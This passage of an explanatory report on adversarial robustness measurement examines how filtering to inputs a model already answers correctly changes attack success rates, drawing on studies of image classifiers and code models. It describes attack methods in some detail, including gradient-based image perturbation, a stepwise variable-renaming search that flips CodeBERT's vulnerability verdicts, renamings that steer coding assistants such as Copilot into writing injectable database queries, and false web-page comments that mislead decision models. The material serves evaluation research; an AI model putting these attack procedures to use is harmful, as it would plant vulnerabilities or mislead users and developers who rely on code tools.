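# Testing adversarial robustness only on inputs a model already gets right, and what this does to reported attack success

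## What is measured when a model is attacked?

Adversarial robustness is how well a machine-learning model keeps giving correct answers when someone alters its inputs to make it fail. To measure it, researchers take a set of inputs with known answers, alter them within agreed limits, and count how often the model answers incorrectly. In many studies, they first discard every input the model gets wrong before any alteration, and count failures only among the rest. This changes the reported number, and it can change which of two models appears more robust.

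### Adversarial examples in pictures and in code

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model answer wrongly. It is usually an ordinary input changed so slightly that a person would see no reason to answer differently. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added a faint pattern to a photograph. This changed the label given by GoogLeNet, an image classifier, from "panda" to "gibbon", as the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes. The pattern changed each colour value by at most about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image can store.

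The pattern looks like noise, but Goodfellow and colleagues computed it from the model. For each colour value they worked out whether raising it or lowering it would increase the model's error, and then moved every value by the same tiny amount in the harmful direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the picture, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters, J the error and ε the size of the step. Changing a single value by ε has almost no effect, but a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values, and the effects add up. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the output shifts by εmn, which grows with n even though no value moves further than ε. Random noise of the same size does far less harm because its changes are as likely to help the model as to hurt it, so they mostly cancel.

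Source code leaves no room for a faint pattern, since one stray character can stop a program from running. A programmer can, however, rename a variable throughout a function without changing what the function does. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code*, give an example in the language C. The function reports whether a buffer, a temporary store of data, is empty:

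```
return buffer->offset == 0;
```

They attacked a classifier they had built to detect security vulnerabilities in functions, using CodeBERT, a language model trained on code. It classified the original function correctly, but its prediction flipped when they renamed `buffer` to `queue`, even though this doesn't change what the function does when it runs.

In *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019) attacked code2vec, a model that reads the body of a function and predicts a name for it. Given a Java function that sorts a list of numbers, code2vec predicted "sort" with 98.54% probability. After they renamed the variable `array` to `ttypes`, it predicted "contains" with 99.97% probability.

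A semantics-preserving change is an edit that leaves the code's behaviour the same. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (2025), a review, lists many ways to rename identifiers, including replacing the name with words of similar meaning, replacing it with random characters (`test_counter` becomes `Bq41wD71`), and adding a suffix to it. Other edits add code that has no effect, or swap one kind of loop for another.

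### What code models do, and how anyone knows they are right

A code model takes program text as input, produces it as output, or does both. Some code models are classifiers, which predict whether a function is vulnerable, whether two functions do the same job, or who wrote a file. Others translate programs between programming languages, repair faulty programs, or generate new ones from descriptions.

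A classifier's answer is right if it matches the known label. Generated code is harder to mark because many different programs can solve the same task. Researchers therefore usually check it with a test suite, a set of programs that run the code on chosen inputs and check the outputs. The usual score is pass@1, the share of coding tasks for which the model's first answer passes every test.

Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, used this score to study renaming. They took functions from HumanEval, a standard set of programming tasks, gave each model the opening lines with the names changed, and asked it to write the rest. They did not show the model the tests, and used them only to mark its answer. In an attack on a code generator, then, a model usually counts as correct if its first answer passes the tests.

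Researchers in this field also use test suites to check the attacker's edits. Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, rebuilt each edited program and ran its own tests to see whether it still behaved like the original. They note that passing the tests does not prove the two versions equivalent.

### What the attacker may do

Researchers call the model under attack the victim model. The experiment is meaningless unless the attacker has limits. Without them, an attacker could replace a photograph of a panda with one of a gibbon, and the model's changed answer would be correct. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) advise researchers to state the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities in every study.

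An attacker may aim for a particular wrong answer or for any wrong answer. Yefet and colleagues chose the wrong answer "contains" in advance and searched for a variable name that would produce it. Yang and colleagues accepted any wrong answer, and the rates defined below also count it as a success. Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows about the model. Yefet and colleagues used the model's internal gradients, while Yang and colleagues queried the victim model and used only its answers and its confidence in them.

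An attacker's capabilities are the changes it may make to an input. For images, each pixel value can usually change only by a limited amount. For code, the changes must not alter what the program does. Yang and colleagues rename only local variables, using names that occur nowhere else in the code, so that a name clash cannot change the program's behaviour.

Even after the limits are set, the result depends heavily on whether the attacker tries a fixed set of changes or searches for the worst one.

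With a fixed set, the researcher prepares the changes beforehand and applies them to every input, regardless of how the victim model responds. Shen and colleagues, for example, replaced descriptive names with placeholders such as `var0` and `var1`. Zhu and colleagues tested AI agents that look for vulnerabilities in real software, and as a point of comparison they applied six standard edits, including renaming, removing comments and inserting dead code. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, succeeded on 63.3% of attempts with the original code and on an average of 45.0% across the six edits. Such tests measure how well a model handles changes of a given kind, but not how badly it would do against an attacker who tailors the changes to it.

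A search does show that, or at least comes closer. The one that Yang and colleagues designed works as follows:

1. A language model proposes natural-sounding substitutes for each variable name.
2. The attack hides each variable in turn and records how far the victim model's confidence in the right answer drops. Variables that cause a large drop go first.
3. It tries every substitute for the first variable. If one of them flips the verdict, the attack has succeeded and stops.
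4. If none does, it keeps the substitute that lowered the victim's confidence most and moves on to the next variable.
5. If it runs out of variables, a second and slower search tries combinations of renamings.

An attack's success rate depends on the strength of its search as well as on the model. In runs against the same CodeBERT vulnerability classifier, steps 1 to 4 succeeded on 49.42% of the functions attacked, and adding step 5 raised this to 53.62%. An older method, which picks variables and replacements largely at random, succeeded on only 35.66%, even though Yang and colleagues gave it the same pool of names. A low success rate may therefore only mean that the attack was weak.

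Random trials are a poor substitute for a search when failures are rare. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, a system fails one time in a billion, and a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of catching a failure.

When an attack tries several altered versions of one input, the success rate also depends on how those versions are counted. *DecisionRobust* (2026), a benchmark for models that make decisions about text and images, reports two rates. The first counts an input as broken if any of its altered versions fools the model, and the second counts every version separately. If one of an input's ten altered versions works, the attack succeeds completely on that input by the first count and one time in ten by the second. The rest of the definitions here use the first count, which is the natural one for an attacker who needs to succeed only once.

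### One experiment on 100 inputs

Suppose a researcher attacks a model on 100 inputs, with these results:

| Before the attack | Under attack | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 50 |
| Right | Wrong | 30 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 20 |

Five terms describe this table.

- Clean accuracy (a) is the share of all inputs that the model handles correctly without an attack. Here it is 80 of 100, or 80%.
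- The eligible inputs are the ones the model handles correctly before any attack, and which a study therefore keeps. Here there are 80.
- The attack success rate (s) is the share of eligible inputs that the model gets wrong under attack: 30 of 80, or 37.5%.
- Robust accuracy (r) is the share of all inputs that the model handles correctly both before and under attack: 50 of 100, or 50%.
- The failure rate under attack is one minus robust accuracy. It is also 50% here, made up of the 30 inputs that the attack broke and the 20 that were wrong from the start.

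The bottom row is tidier than real data. If a model gets 20 inputs wrong, renaming a variable might well lead it to get one or two of them right. These recoveries do not raise robust accuracy as defined here, because the model still got the original inputs wrong.

Robust accuracy also has a stricter, ideal meaning. *RobustBench* (2020), a standard benchmark for image classifiers, defines it as the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under all permitted changes. Researchers can't try every change, so they run strong attacks and count the inputs the model still classifies correctly. The measured figure is therefore an upper bound, and a better attack may lower it. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, which runs four attacks and counts an input as broken if any of them works. AutoAttack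 gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but one case, and the difference was larger than 10% in 13 of 49 cases.

Real results can be much worse than those in the table. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports a standard image classifier with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy.

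TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, part of the documentation for a software library that attacks language models, gives an example between the extremes. The victim model classified film reviews as positive or negative. It got 43 of 200 reviews wrong before any attack, and TextAttack skipped those. TextAttack attacked the other 157 and succeeded on 128, a success rate of 81.5%. The model stayed correct on the remaining 29, or 14.5% of all 200 reviews, so its failure rate under attack was 85.5% (calculated here, not published by TextAttack).

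### Two numbers for one result

This causes trouble because papers don't all use the same words for the same fractions. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) defines attack success rate as above, over the initially correct inputs only, as do Yang and colleagues. *SoundBreak* (2026), a study of soundtrack attacks on models that combine sound, pictures and text, gives the usual reason, which is to keep the model's ordinary mistakes from inflating the attack's score.

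But *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025) gives a formula under the same name that divides by the whole test set. It counts every input whose altered version the model gets wrong, whether or not the model got the original right. Carlini and colleagues noted in a 2019 footnote that papers differ on whether the model must first get the original input right, and that some count any change of answer as a success.

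If a model makes no mistakes before the attack, testing only on inputs it gets right makes no difference. Attack success rate then equals one minus robust accuracy, as *RobustBlack* (2024) notes. Code models are often far less accurate. The CodeBERT vulnerability classifier that Yang and colleagues attacked had a clean accuracy of 63.76%, so a success rate computed only on correctly classified inputs excludes more than a third of its test functions.

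Two teams could therefore run the experiment in the table with the same model, attack and 100 inputs, and get the same result on every input. The first would report an attack success rate of 37.5% and the second 50%, without either making an arithmetic error.

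## Why do many studies attack only inputs the model already gets right?

Researchers who discard inputs the model already gets wrong mostly do so to avoid crediting the attack with the model's own mistakes. For example, if a classifier labels a vulnerable function safe both before and after an attacker renames a variable, the renaming did not cause the error. Researchers also have practical reasons related to query counts, comparisons between models and computing time, though some of these are weaker than they seem.

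### Mistakes the attack did not cause

Many researchers build this idea into their definition of an attack. Nguyen, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Code Models with Discriminative Graph Patterns*, describe adversarial changes as edits that make a code model's predictions go "from correct to wrong". Du, Wen and colleagues (2023), in *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code*, put the same condition in symbols:

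f(x′) ≠ f(x) = y

Here f is the model, x the original code, x′ the altered code and y the correct label. The second half of the condition, f(x) = y, requires the model to be correct before the attack, so an attack on an input the model already gets wrong cannot count as a success.

Attacking only inputs the model already gets right is hard to fault as a way of judging attacks. Otherwise, an attack that did nothing would count as successful on every input the model got wrong, and would do best against the worst models. The practice is less convincing as a way of judging models, because a missed vulnerability harms the people relying on a detector whether or not an attacker caused the miss.

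The filter also requires the correct answers, which an attacker may not have. Nguyen and colleagues assume an attacker who sees the model's output but not the true label, so this attacker couldn't tell which inputs are eligible. Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* that the evaluator holds the labels in their experiments. They describe their main goal as controlled testing, not a demonstration against a real service.

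### Successes that cost nothing

An attack usually stops as soon as the model gives a wrong answer. If the model already gets the original input wrong, the attack counts as a success after one query and no edits. Including these inputs raises the success rate and makes the attack seem to need fewer queries and edits than it does.

In the earlier example with 100 inputs, the attack succeeded on 30 and failed on 50, and the model already got the other 20 wrong. If each of the 30 successes took 300 queries, the average is 300 queries per success. Counting the 20 inputs that were already wrong as successes that took no queries lowers the average to 180.

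Including inputs the model already gets wrong also distorts the average size of the changes. In the film-review example from TextAttack's documentation, DeepWordBug, an attack that misspells words, succeeded on 128 reviews and skipped 43 that the model already got wrong. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) introduced the library in *TextAttack*, where they ran DeepWordBug on the same type of model and the same collection of reviews. It changed 16.8% of the words on average. If that average held for the 128 successes, adding 43 reviews with no changes would lower it to 12.6% (calculated here). The attack would appear to need a quarter fewer edits, even though its edits to each review were the same.

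Including misclassified inputs at zero queries each lowers an attack's average query count more when the model is less accurate. Du and colleagues found that MHM, an attack that renames variables by random sampling, made an average of 1,877 queries against a CodeBERT vulnerability classifier with 98.70% accuracy. Including the misclassified functions would lower this average only to about 1,853. If the classifier's accuracy were 63.76%, like that of the one Yang and colleagues attacked, the average would drop to about 1,197 (both adjusted averages are calculated here).

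Some researchers measure robustness as the smallest change that makes the model fail, and take the mean or median over all inputs. Carlini and colleagues give a formula for this in their guide. An input the model already gets wrong scores zero, since no change is needed. If the model gets more than half of its inputs wrong, the median is therefore zero, no matter how hard the others are to break. That median is a reasonable measure of the model, but it doesn't measure how well the attack works.

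These distortions are a good reason to leave already-wrong inputs out of the averages for queries and edits, but not out of every number in a paper. A researcher can average queries over the inputs the model originally got right and still report robust accuracy over all inputs.

### Separating the attack from the model's accuracy

Du and colleagues skip misclassified inputs "to mitigate the effect of model performance". *RobustBlack*, which tests attacks on image classifiers, explains the argument more fully. Robust accuracy depends on both a model's original accuracy and its resistance to attack, so a model can score badly simply because it makes many ordinary mistakes. The paper therefore favors attack success rate.

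The success rate is the share of right answers that the attack overturned, so in one sense it does remove clean accuracy from the calculation, but that share may not be what a reader wants to know. Morris and colleagues trained a small text classifier on 3,000 examples in the ordinary way, and trained another version on inputs altered by TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with synonyms. They tested both against a different attack, which introduces typing errors. The success rates below were calculated for this report from their accuracy figures.

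| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.30% | 59.01% | 23.7% |
| Against TextFooler | 61.85% | 52.60% | 15.0% |

The first model gives more right answers both with and without the attack, even though the second is more robust by success rate. Training against TextFooler lowered the second model's clean accuracy by more than 15 points, so it has fewer right answers to lose. The last column is useful for studying how often typing errors overturn a correct answer, but it would mislead someone choosing a model to use.

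The separation is also incomplete because accuracy, though no longer in the formula, still determines which inputs are tested. The 61.85% of inputs that the second model got right may well be easier, on average, than the 77.30% that the first got right.

### Saving computing time

Attacks that search for a successful change can be slow, so it makes sense to skip inputs the model already gets wrong, which can't count as successes. Morris and colleagues tested their attacks on 1,000 examples from most datasets but only 100 from IMDB, a collection of long film reviews, because some attacks took more than four days to run on 1,000 reviews. Du and colleagues made over 100 million queries in attacks on more than 150,000 programs.

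However, the saving depends on when the attack stops. If it stops at the first wrong answer, an input the model already gets wrong takes only one query, so skipping it saves almost nothing. Skipping saves a lot only if the researcher would otherwise keep searching, for instance to see whether the model's answer can be changed at all.

A study can skip attacking inputs the model already gets wrong and still include them in the total. TextAttack counted the 43 skipped film reviews as errors in its accuracy under attack. Saving computing time is a reason not to attack these inputs, but it doesn't justify leaving them out of the reported results.

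### Which definition needs the filter?

Researchers disagree about what an adversarial example is, and the filter does a different job under each definition. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions in the literature into three. Write h(x) for the model's answer to the original input and c(x) for the correct answer, with h(x′) and c(x′) for the altered input. An altered input within the permitted limits is then a successful adversarial example if:

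- **Prediction change:** h(x′) ≠ h(x). The model's answer differs from the one it gave before.
- **Corrupted instance:** h(x′) ≠ c(x). The model's answer differs from the correct answer to the original input.
- **Error region:** h(x′) ≠ c(x′). The model's answer is wrong for the altered input itself.

For the vulnerable function that the classifier calls safe, the correct answer stays "vulnerable" because renaming a variable doesn't remove the flaw. The table shows whether the attacker succeeds under each definition.

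| Attacker's action | Model's answer | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | Safe | No | Yes | Yes |
| Renames a variable | Still safe | No | Yes | Yes |
| Renames a variable | Now vulnerable | Yes | No | No |

The corrupted-instance and error-region definitions count an input the model already gets wrong as a successful attack, even if the attacker does nothing. Diochnos and colleagues show that whenever the attacker cannot change the input, the risk under either definition equals the model's ordinary error rate, while the risk under the prediction-change definition is zero. A study that uses the corrupted-instance or error-region definition to measure an attack's strength therefore needs to filter out inputs the model already gets wrong, or correct for those errors in some other way.

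Prediction change handles the first two rows correctly but not the third, where the renaming corrected the model's mistake. The definition counts this recovery as a successful attack. The success rate formula in *RobustBlack* does the same, since it counts every change of answer over all inputs. The filter solves this problem too, because a recovery can only happen on an input the model first got wrong.

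Diochnos and colleagues said almost the opposite about which definition depends on the model being right at first, because they wanted to guarantee that the altered input ends up misclassified. Prediction change guarantees this only if the model was right originally and the alteration leaves the correct answer unchanged. The corrupted-instance definition needs only the second condition, and the error-region definition needs neither, so they recommend the error region. The two conclusions are compatible because Diochnos and colleagues want to know whether the model is wrong after the attack, while a study of attack strength also has to establish that the attack made it wrong.

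Another way to do that is to subtract the model's original error rate from its error rate under attack, as in work by Suggala and colleagues that Diochnos and colleagues mention. With the 100 inputs above, this gives 50% − 20% = 30%. Like the filter, this method counts only the 30 inputs that the attack made the model get wrong, but it divides by all 100 inputs instead of the 80 the model originally got right.

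The choice hardly matters for very accurate models. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues point out that the three definitions nearly coincide when a classifier is usually right and small changes rarely alter the correct answer. Many code models aren't accurate enough to meet the first condition. The CodeBERT models that Nguyen and colleagues attacked would have got about 121 of 4,000 test pairs wrong when detecting duplicate code, but about 990 of 2,732 functions wrong when predicting vulnerabilities (calculated here from their accuracy figures).

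### How the habit spread

Both approaches have a long history in image research. Diochnos and colleagues trace the prediction-change definition to the paper by Szegedy and colleagues that made adversarial images widely known, and note that it assumes the model's original answer is correct. Later work on training robust classifiers used the corrupted-instance definition, which can be applied to every image. Carlini and colleagues record in their footnote that practice varied by 2019. They ask every study to report clean accuracy as well, whichever rule it follows. This lets a reader convert one kind of rate into the other.

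In research on text, the practice of attacking only inputs the model already gets right became part of the software. The TextAttack library skips inputs the model already gets wrong and keeps a running count of "Succeeded / Failed / Skipped / Total", so its users apply this filter by default. Morris and colleagues compared published attacks by success rate and the share of words changed. For TextFooler against BERT, a widely used language model, they listed original figures of 86.7% and 16.7% on film reviews, and got 88.7% and 18.7% when they ran it themselves.

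Work on code followed the same pattern. When Du and colleagues skipped misclassified programs in 2023, they called this a common setting and cited two earlier attacks as precedents, MHM from 2020 and ALERT, the 2022 renaming attack by Yang and colleagues. They also said that it excluded only a small proportion of their inputs. This was true because their classifiers were between 96% and almost 100% accurate, but skipping misclassified inputs can remove a large part of the test set for weaker models.

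### What researchers do now

The filter remains common in 2026. Duan and colleagues use it in Strike, an attack that rewrites blocks of code and then renames identifiers. For classifiers, they attack only the inputs that the model gets right. The filter is harder to apply to their third task, in which the model writes a short description of what a piece of code does, because there is no single correct description.

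Duan and colleagues score each description with BLEU-4, which measures how many runs of up to four words the description shares with a reference written in advance. They count an attack as successful if the score falls to zero. They therefore keep only inputs that score above zero before the attack, explaining that descriptions that already had no overlap with the reference would otherwise count as successful attacks.

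The rule follows from Strike's definition of success, but a score above zero is a much weaker standard than "handled correctly". A poor description stays in the test if it happens to share a four-word phrase with the reference, while a good one may be excluded. For example, if the reference is "returns the index of the first match", then "finds where the first match occurs" is a fair description, but the two share no run of four words. It scores zero under strict BLEU-4, so Strike would skip it. For the same reason, an attack can "succeed" by making the model phrase a correct description differently.

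*DecisionRobust*, published in October 2026, applies the filter separately to each model. It tests decision models, which pick from a list of options without writing out any reasoning. The attack success rate for a model covers only the inputs it answered correctly without an attack and for which it gave a valid response under attack. The denominator therefore differs between models, and it is zero if a model gets everything wrong, because an attack then has no right answers to overturn. One model, KEV, had no eligible inputs in a small set of questions about security incidents, so the benchmark gives no attack success rate for it there.

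The filter establishes that the model answered the original question correctly, but it can't show that the altered question still has the same answer. If the edit changed the correct answer, a model that changes its answer may not have made an error. *DecisionRobust* therefore also gives each altered question to two other language models, and counts an attack as confirmed only if both still reach the original answer. For the decision model Jev, this cut the success rate from 69.7% to 36.6% with the denominator unchanged. The first figure uses the corrupted-instance definition, and the second comes closer to the error-region definition.

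RobustBench doesn't need to filter out images the model already gets wrong, because it reports robust accuracy over all images rather than an attack's contribution. A classifier's failure rate under attack can be much higher than the attack's success rate. *RobustBlack* lists a robust accuracy of 25.32% for one small defended classifier, which means the classifier fails on 74.68% of images under attack. Yet the success rate listed for AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks, is only 50.53%. Most of the gap comes from images the classifier gets wrong even without an attack.

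A study can also use both approaches. In *Too Fast to Doubt?*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) planted false comments in web pages to make decision models click a particular wrong button. They calculated the attack's success rate over all tasks, including those a model got wrong on the clean page. They excluded those tasks only in a separate analysis of how confident the models were in their mistakes.

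Their results show that an unfiltered success rate can include tasks the model already got wrong. On multiplication tasks, the model Luna Decisions was right 63.3% of the time on clean pages, and comments stating a false result succeeded 89.6% of the time. Overturning every right answer would account for only 63.3 points, so at least 26.3% of the tasks must have been both wrong beforehand and counted as successes (calculated here). In some of these, the comment may have moved the model from one wrong button to the one the attacker wanted. In others, the model might have clicked that button anyway, and the two cases are indistinguishable from the success rate alone.

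## How do test suites decide which code counts as correctly handled?

In studies of models that write code, tests usually determine both which tasks are eligible and whether an attack has worked. They can also show whether the attacker's edits left a program's behaviour unchanged.

### From the unchanged task to a failed test

A typical attack on a code generator goes like this:

1. The model receives the unchanged task and writes a program.
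2. The researchers run the program against every test in the task's suite.
3. If it passes them all, the task is eligible. If it fails even one, they don't attack the task.
4. The attacker alters the input without changing what any code in it does.
5. The model writes a new program from the altered input.
6. The researchers run the new program against the same tests. One failed test counts as a successful attack. If there is none, the attacker tries another alteration until the allowed number of queries runs out.

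*XOXO* (Štorek, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) used this procedure to study AI coding assistants, which complete a developer's code and automatically add other code from the same project to the model's input. An attacker who contributes to the project can edit that other code but not the developer's request. To imitate this, the researchers gave the model three solved tasks along with each new one, and the attack renamed functions and variables in the solved tasks.

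One of the tasks asks for a function called `derivative`. It takes the coefficients of a polynomial as a list and returns the coefficients of its derivative. The list [3, 1, 2, 4, 5] stands for 3 + x + 2x² + 4x³ + 5x⁴, whose derivative is 1 + 4x + 12x² + 20x³, so the function should return [1, 4, 12, 20]. Under attack, the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 wrote a function that goes wrong only on lists with a single entry. A simplified version might look like this:

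```
def derivative(xs):
    if len(xs) <= 1:
        return [0]
    result = []
    for i in range(1, len(xs)):
        result.append(xs[i] * i)
    return result
```

Suppose the model had written the same function before the attack, but without the `if` check and its `return [0]`, and that the suite has four tests. The first two are examples from the task description, and the other two are invented for this illustration.

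| Input | Expected | Before the attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 2, 4, 5] | [1, 4, 12, 20] | Pass | Pass |
| [1, 2, 3] | [2, 6] | Pass | Pass |
| [5, 0, 2] | [0, 4] | Pass | Pass |
| [7] | [] | Pass | Fail: returns [0] |

The original program passes all four tests, so the task is eligible. The new program fails one, so the attack succeeds.

The two examples in the description don't show what to return for a constant such as 7. Returning [0] is defensible, but only an empty list passes the last test. If the model had returned [0] from the start, the task would have been ineligible. Without the last test, the attack would have failed. The people who write the tests therefore influence both which tasks a study keeps and how often the attack succeeds.

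### Choosing the eligible tasks

Štorek and colleagues tested eight models on two standard collections of short Python problems, HumanEval+ (164 tasks) and MBPP+ (378 tasks). Without an attack, pass@1 ranged from 43.62% for Llama 3.1 8B on MBPP+ to 87.20% for Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B on HumanEval+. They defined the attack success rate as the percentage of correct outputs that the attack turned incorrect, so Llama's rate on MBPP+ excludes more than half of the tasks. On HumanEval+, 83 tasks were eligible for Llama and 143 for Qwen (calculated here from each model's pass@1).

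Here a task's eligibility depends on a single answer. This is risky because a language model normally chooses its words partly at random, so it may pass a task once and fail it the next time on the same input. An attack that queries the model hundreds of times would eventually hit one of these ordinary failures, which would then be counted as a successful attack. Štorek and colleagues therefore set the temperature, which controls the randomness, to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely next word. They note that even this doesn't make Anthropic's models fully repeatable.

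The tests also guide the attack. Each query produces a new program, which is tested for correctness before the search continues. In the experiments on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, attacks took an average of 20 to 501 queries, depending on the model and the search method. Testing during the attack assumes that the attacker can recreate the developer's setup and check the results. Štorek and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing out that organisations tend to standardise on a few assistants and models, which an insider could run privately.

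### Checking that an altered program still behaves as before

In the XOXO experiments, the attacker edits only the surrounding code and leaves the task unchanged, so the task's tests remain valid. When the victim model is a classifier, however, the attacker edits the program that the model has to judge. If an edit accidentally removes a vulnerability, "safe" becomes the correct answer, and the model is right to change its verdict. Researchers have to run the altered program to rule this out.

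Duan and colleagues developed Strike, an attack that rewrites blocks of code and renames identifiers. They first examined every altered program without running it. For a renaming, they checked that the new name replaced the old one everywhere in its scope and clashed with no other name. Renamings passed 99.58% of the time, and rewritten loops and branches passed 92.64% of the time. An attack counted as successful only if its edits passed.

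They then ran programs from the Juliet suite, which contains complete C programs with functions labelled vulnerable or benign. Most of their data consists of fragments that can't run alone. They put each altered function back into its original source file, left everything else unchanged, and compiled and ran the original and altered versions in the same way. They ran each original test case three times and kept only those with a consistent result. An altered vulnerable function had to produce the same category of failure as the original, while an altered benign function had to finish normally with the same output.

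| Victim model | Eligible functions | Checkable | Behaved as before | Success before the check | Success after the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 1,742 | 88.29% | 98.61% | 98.82% | 97.57% |
| CodeGPT | 1,782 | 88.16% | 98.78% | 98.71% | 97.62% |
| CodeT5 | 1,738 | 87.80% | 98.39% | 97.83% | 96.35% |

The last three columns cover only the functions the team could check. Among these, broken edits account for very little of Strike's success, since the rate falls by less than 1.5 points for each model.

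Dropping the functions that couldn't be checked narrows the sample further, after the usual filter has removed those the model misclassified. CodeBERT correctly classified 1,742 of the 2,732 functions in its test set, and the team could check 1,538 of those, so the final success rate of 97.57% covers 56% of the original test set. Strike also fooled CodeBERT on nearly all of the 204 unchecked functions. If its edits changed the behaviour of all 204, the success rate after the check would be about 86% across the 1,742 correctly classified functions, and if they changed none, it would be about 98% (calculated here).

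Duan and colleagues acknowledge that the missing cases may bias the result. Their rule excludes any case that doesn't compile, which would seem to include functions that stopped compiling because of the attacker's edit. Those cases are the clearest examples of a bad edit and should count as failures.

Which functions the team ran is also worth confirming, because their training, validation and test sets for this task add up to 27,318 functions, exactly the size that Štorek and colleagues give for Devign, a different collection of C functions from real software. CodeBERT's accuracy of 63.76% is also identical to the figure in the 2022 renaming study by Yang, Shi and colleagues.

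### Deciding what counts as a successful attack

If any failed test counts as a successful attack, success includes both a program that crashes at once and one that mishandles a single unusual input. An attacker who wants to plant a security hole is best served by a program that does its job but is vulnerable, because a developer will notice and discard a program that doesn't work.

In a demonstration against the assistant GitHub Copilot, Štorek and colleagues renamed a variable from `USE_RAW_QUERIES` to `RAW_QUERIES`. Copilot then wrote a search feature that put the user's text into a database query without making it safe, which would let an attacker type database commands into the search box. Ordinary searches could still work, so the code could pass tests that try nothing else.

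Catching such code takes two sets of tests for the same task. *CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) does this for 119 tasks in five programming languages, covering 31 types of weakness. The functional tests check that the program meets the task description. The security tests run it on hostile inputs and check the outcome, for example by timing the program to see whether a crafted input can make it hang, or by running C code with a tool that detects reads outside the permitted memory. The task descriptions don't mention security, since many developers wouldn't mention it either.

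Peng and colleagues also wrote at least two reference programs for each task. One passes all the tests, and the other passes the functional tests but fails at least one security test. Together they show that a working program can have the weakness and that a programmer can avoid it without losing required functions. Without the secure program, readers could not rule out that a model failed a security test only because the task was impossible to do safely.

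Štorek and colleagues used the Python tasks from CWEval to test whether their attack could plant vulnerabilities. Pass@1 without an attack was between 36% and 52%. They counted an attack as successful only if the new program passed every functional test and failed at least one security test. This reverses the scoring of some outcomes:

| Program written under attack | Success when the goal is a bug? | Success when the goal is a vulnerability? |
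|---|---|---|
| Passes the functional and security tests | No | No |
| Passes the functional tests, fails a security test | No | Yes |
| Fails a functional test | Yes | No |

An attack that breaks every program would have a success rate of 100% for bugs and 0% for vulnerabilities. A low success rate for vulnerabilities therefore doesn't mean that the model kept writing good code.

Paired tests are also useful without an attacker. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) ran CWEval on 32 models and collected 380,800 programs. They call a program that passes the functional tests "functionally plausible", because passing doesn't prove that it is correct. One of their measures is the share of these programs that fail a security test. It is much like an attack success rate, since it leaves out programs that fail the functional tests, and it is undefined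 when no program passes them.

Google's Gemini models seem to have improved much more when insecure programs are counted as a share of working programs instead of all programs. Peng and colleagues reported that 68.99% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's programs passed the functional tests and 38.09% passed both the functional and security tests, so 31% of all its programs worked but were insecure. Santos de Moura and colleagues put this figure at 28% for the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro, which wrote working programs 94% of the time. As a share of working programs, the insecure ones fell from 45% to about 30% (calculated here). This share is more relevant to a developer who discards whatever doesn't work and uses the rest.

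Looking only at that share can be misleading. Peng and colleagues tested CodeLlama 7B before and after SafeCoder, a method of training models to write safer code. The share of its working programs that were insecure fell slightly, from 55% to 52% (calculated here), but the share of all its programs that worked halved, from 30.77% to 15.35%. They suspect that the model had learned to avoid security-sensitive code instead of writing it safely. Earlier evaluations had missed this because they tested function and security on separate sets of tasks.

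### Code translation

A code translation model receives a program in one language and must write an equivalent program in another. Evaluating an attack on it requires tests in both languages, to check whether the attacker's version of the source program still works and whether the model's translation does.

*Assessing and Improving Syntactic Adversarial Robustness of Pre-trained Models for Code Translation* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) tests translation between Java and Python on 200 functions. Ten postgraduate students wrote five tests for each function and checked one another's work. The attack rewrites the source in four ways, such as turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop or `a > b` into `b < a`, and tries the possible combinations. The altered source must pass the same tests as the original. The attack succeeds if the translation of any altered version fails a test.

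The team didn't attack functions that the model already translated wrongly, but it didn't delete them either. It put them into the final test set unchanged, where they count as failures. Robust accuracy therefore covers all 200 functions. The team also reports a "robust drop", one minus robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy. In the notation used earlier, this is

1 − r/a = s

because r/a is the share of originally correct answers that survive the attack. For CodeT5 translating Java into Python, clean accuracy was 76% and robust accuracy 60%, which gives a drop of 21.05%. In whole functions, the model got 152 right at first, and the attack broke 32 of them (calculated here). A reader can therefore see both how often the attack overturned a correct translation and how often the model ended up wrong.

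The team also retests functions to which none of the rewriting rules apply, leaving them unchanged. If the model translated these functions correctly at first, they count as having survived the attack, even though they were never altered. This makes the model look somewhat more robust than if the team had counted only altered functions.

### Program repair

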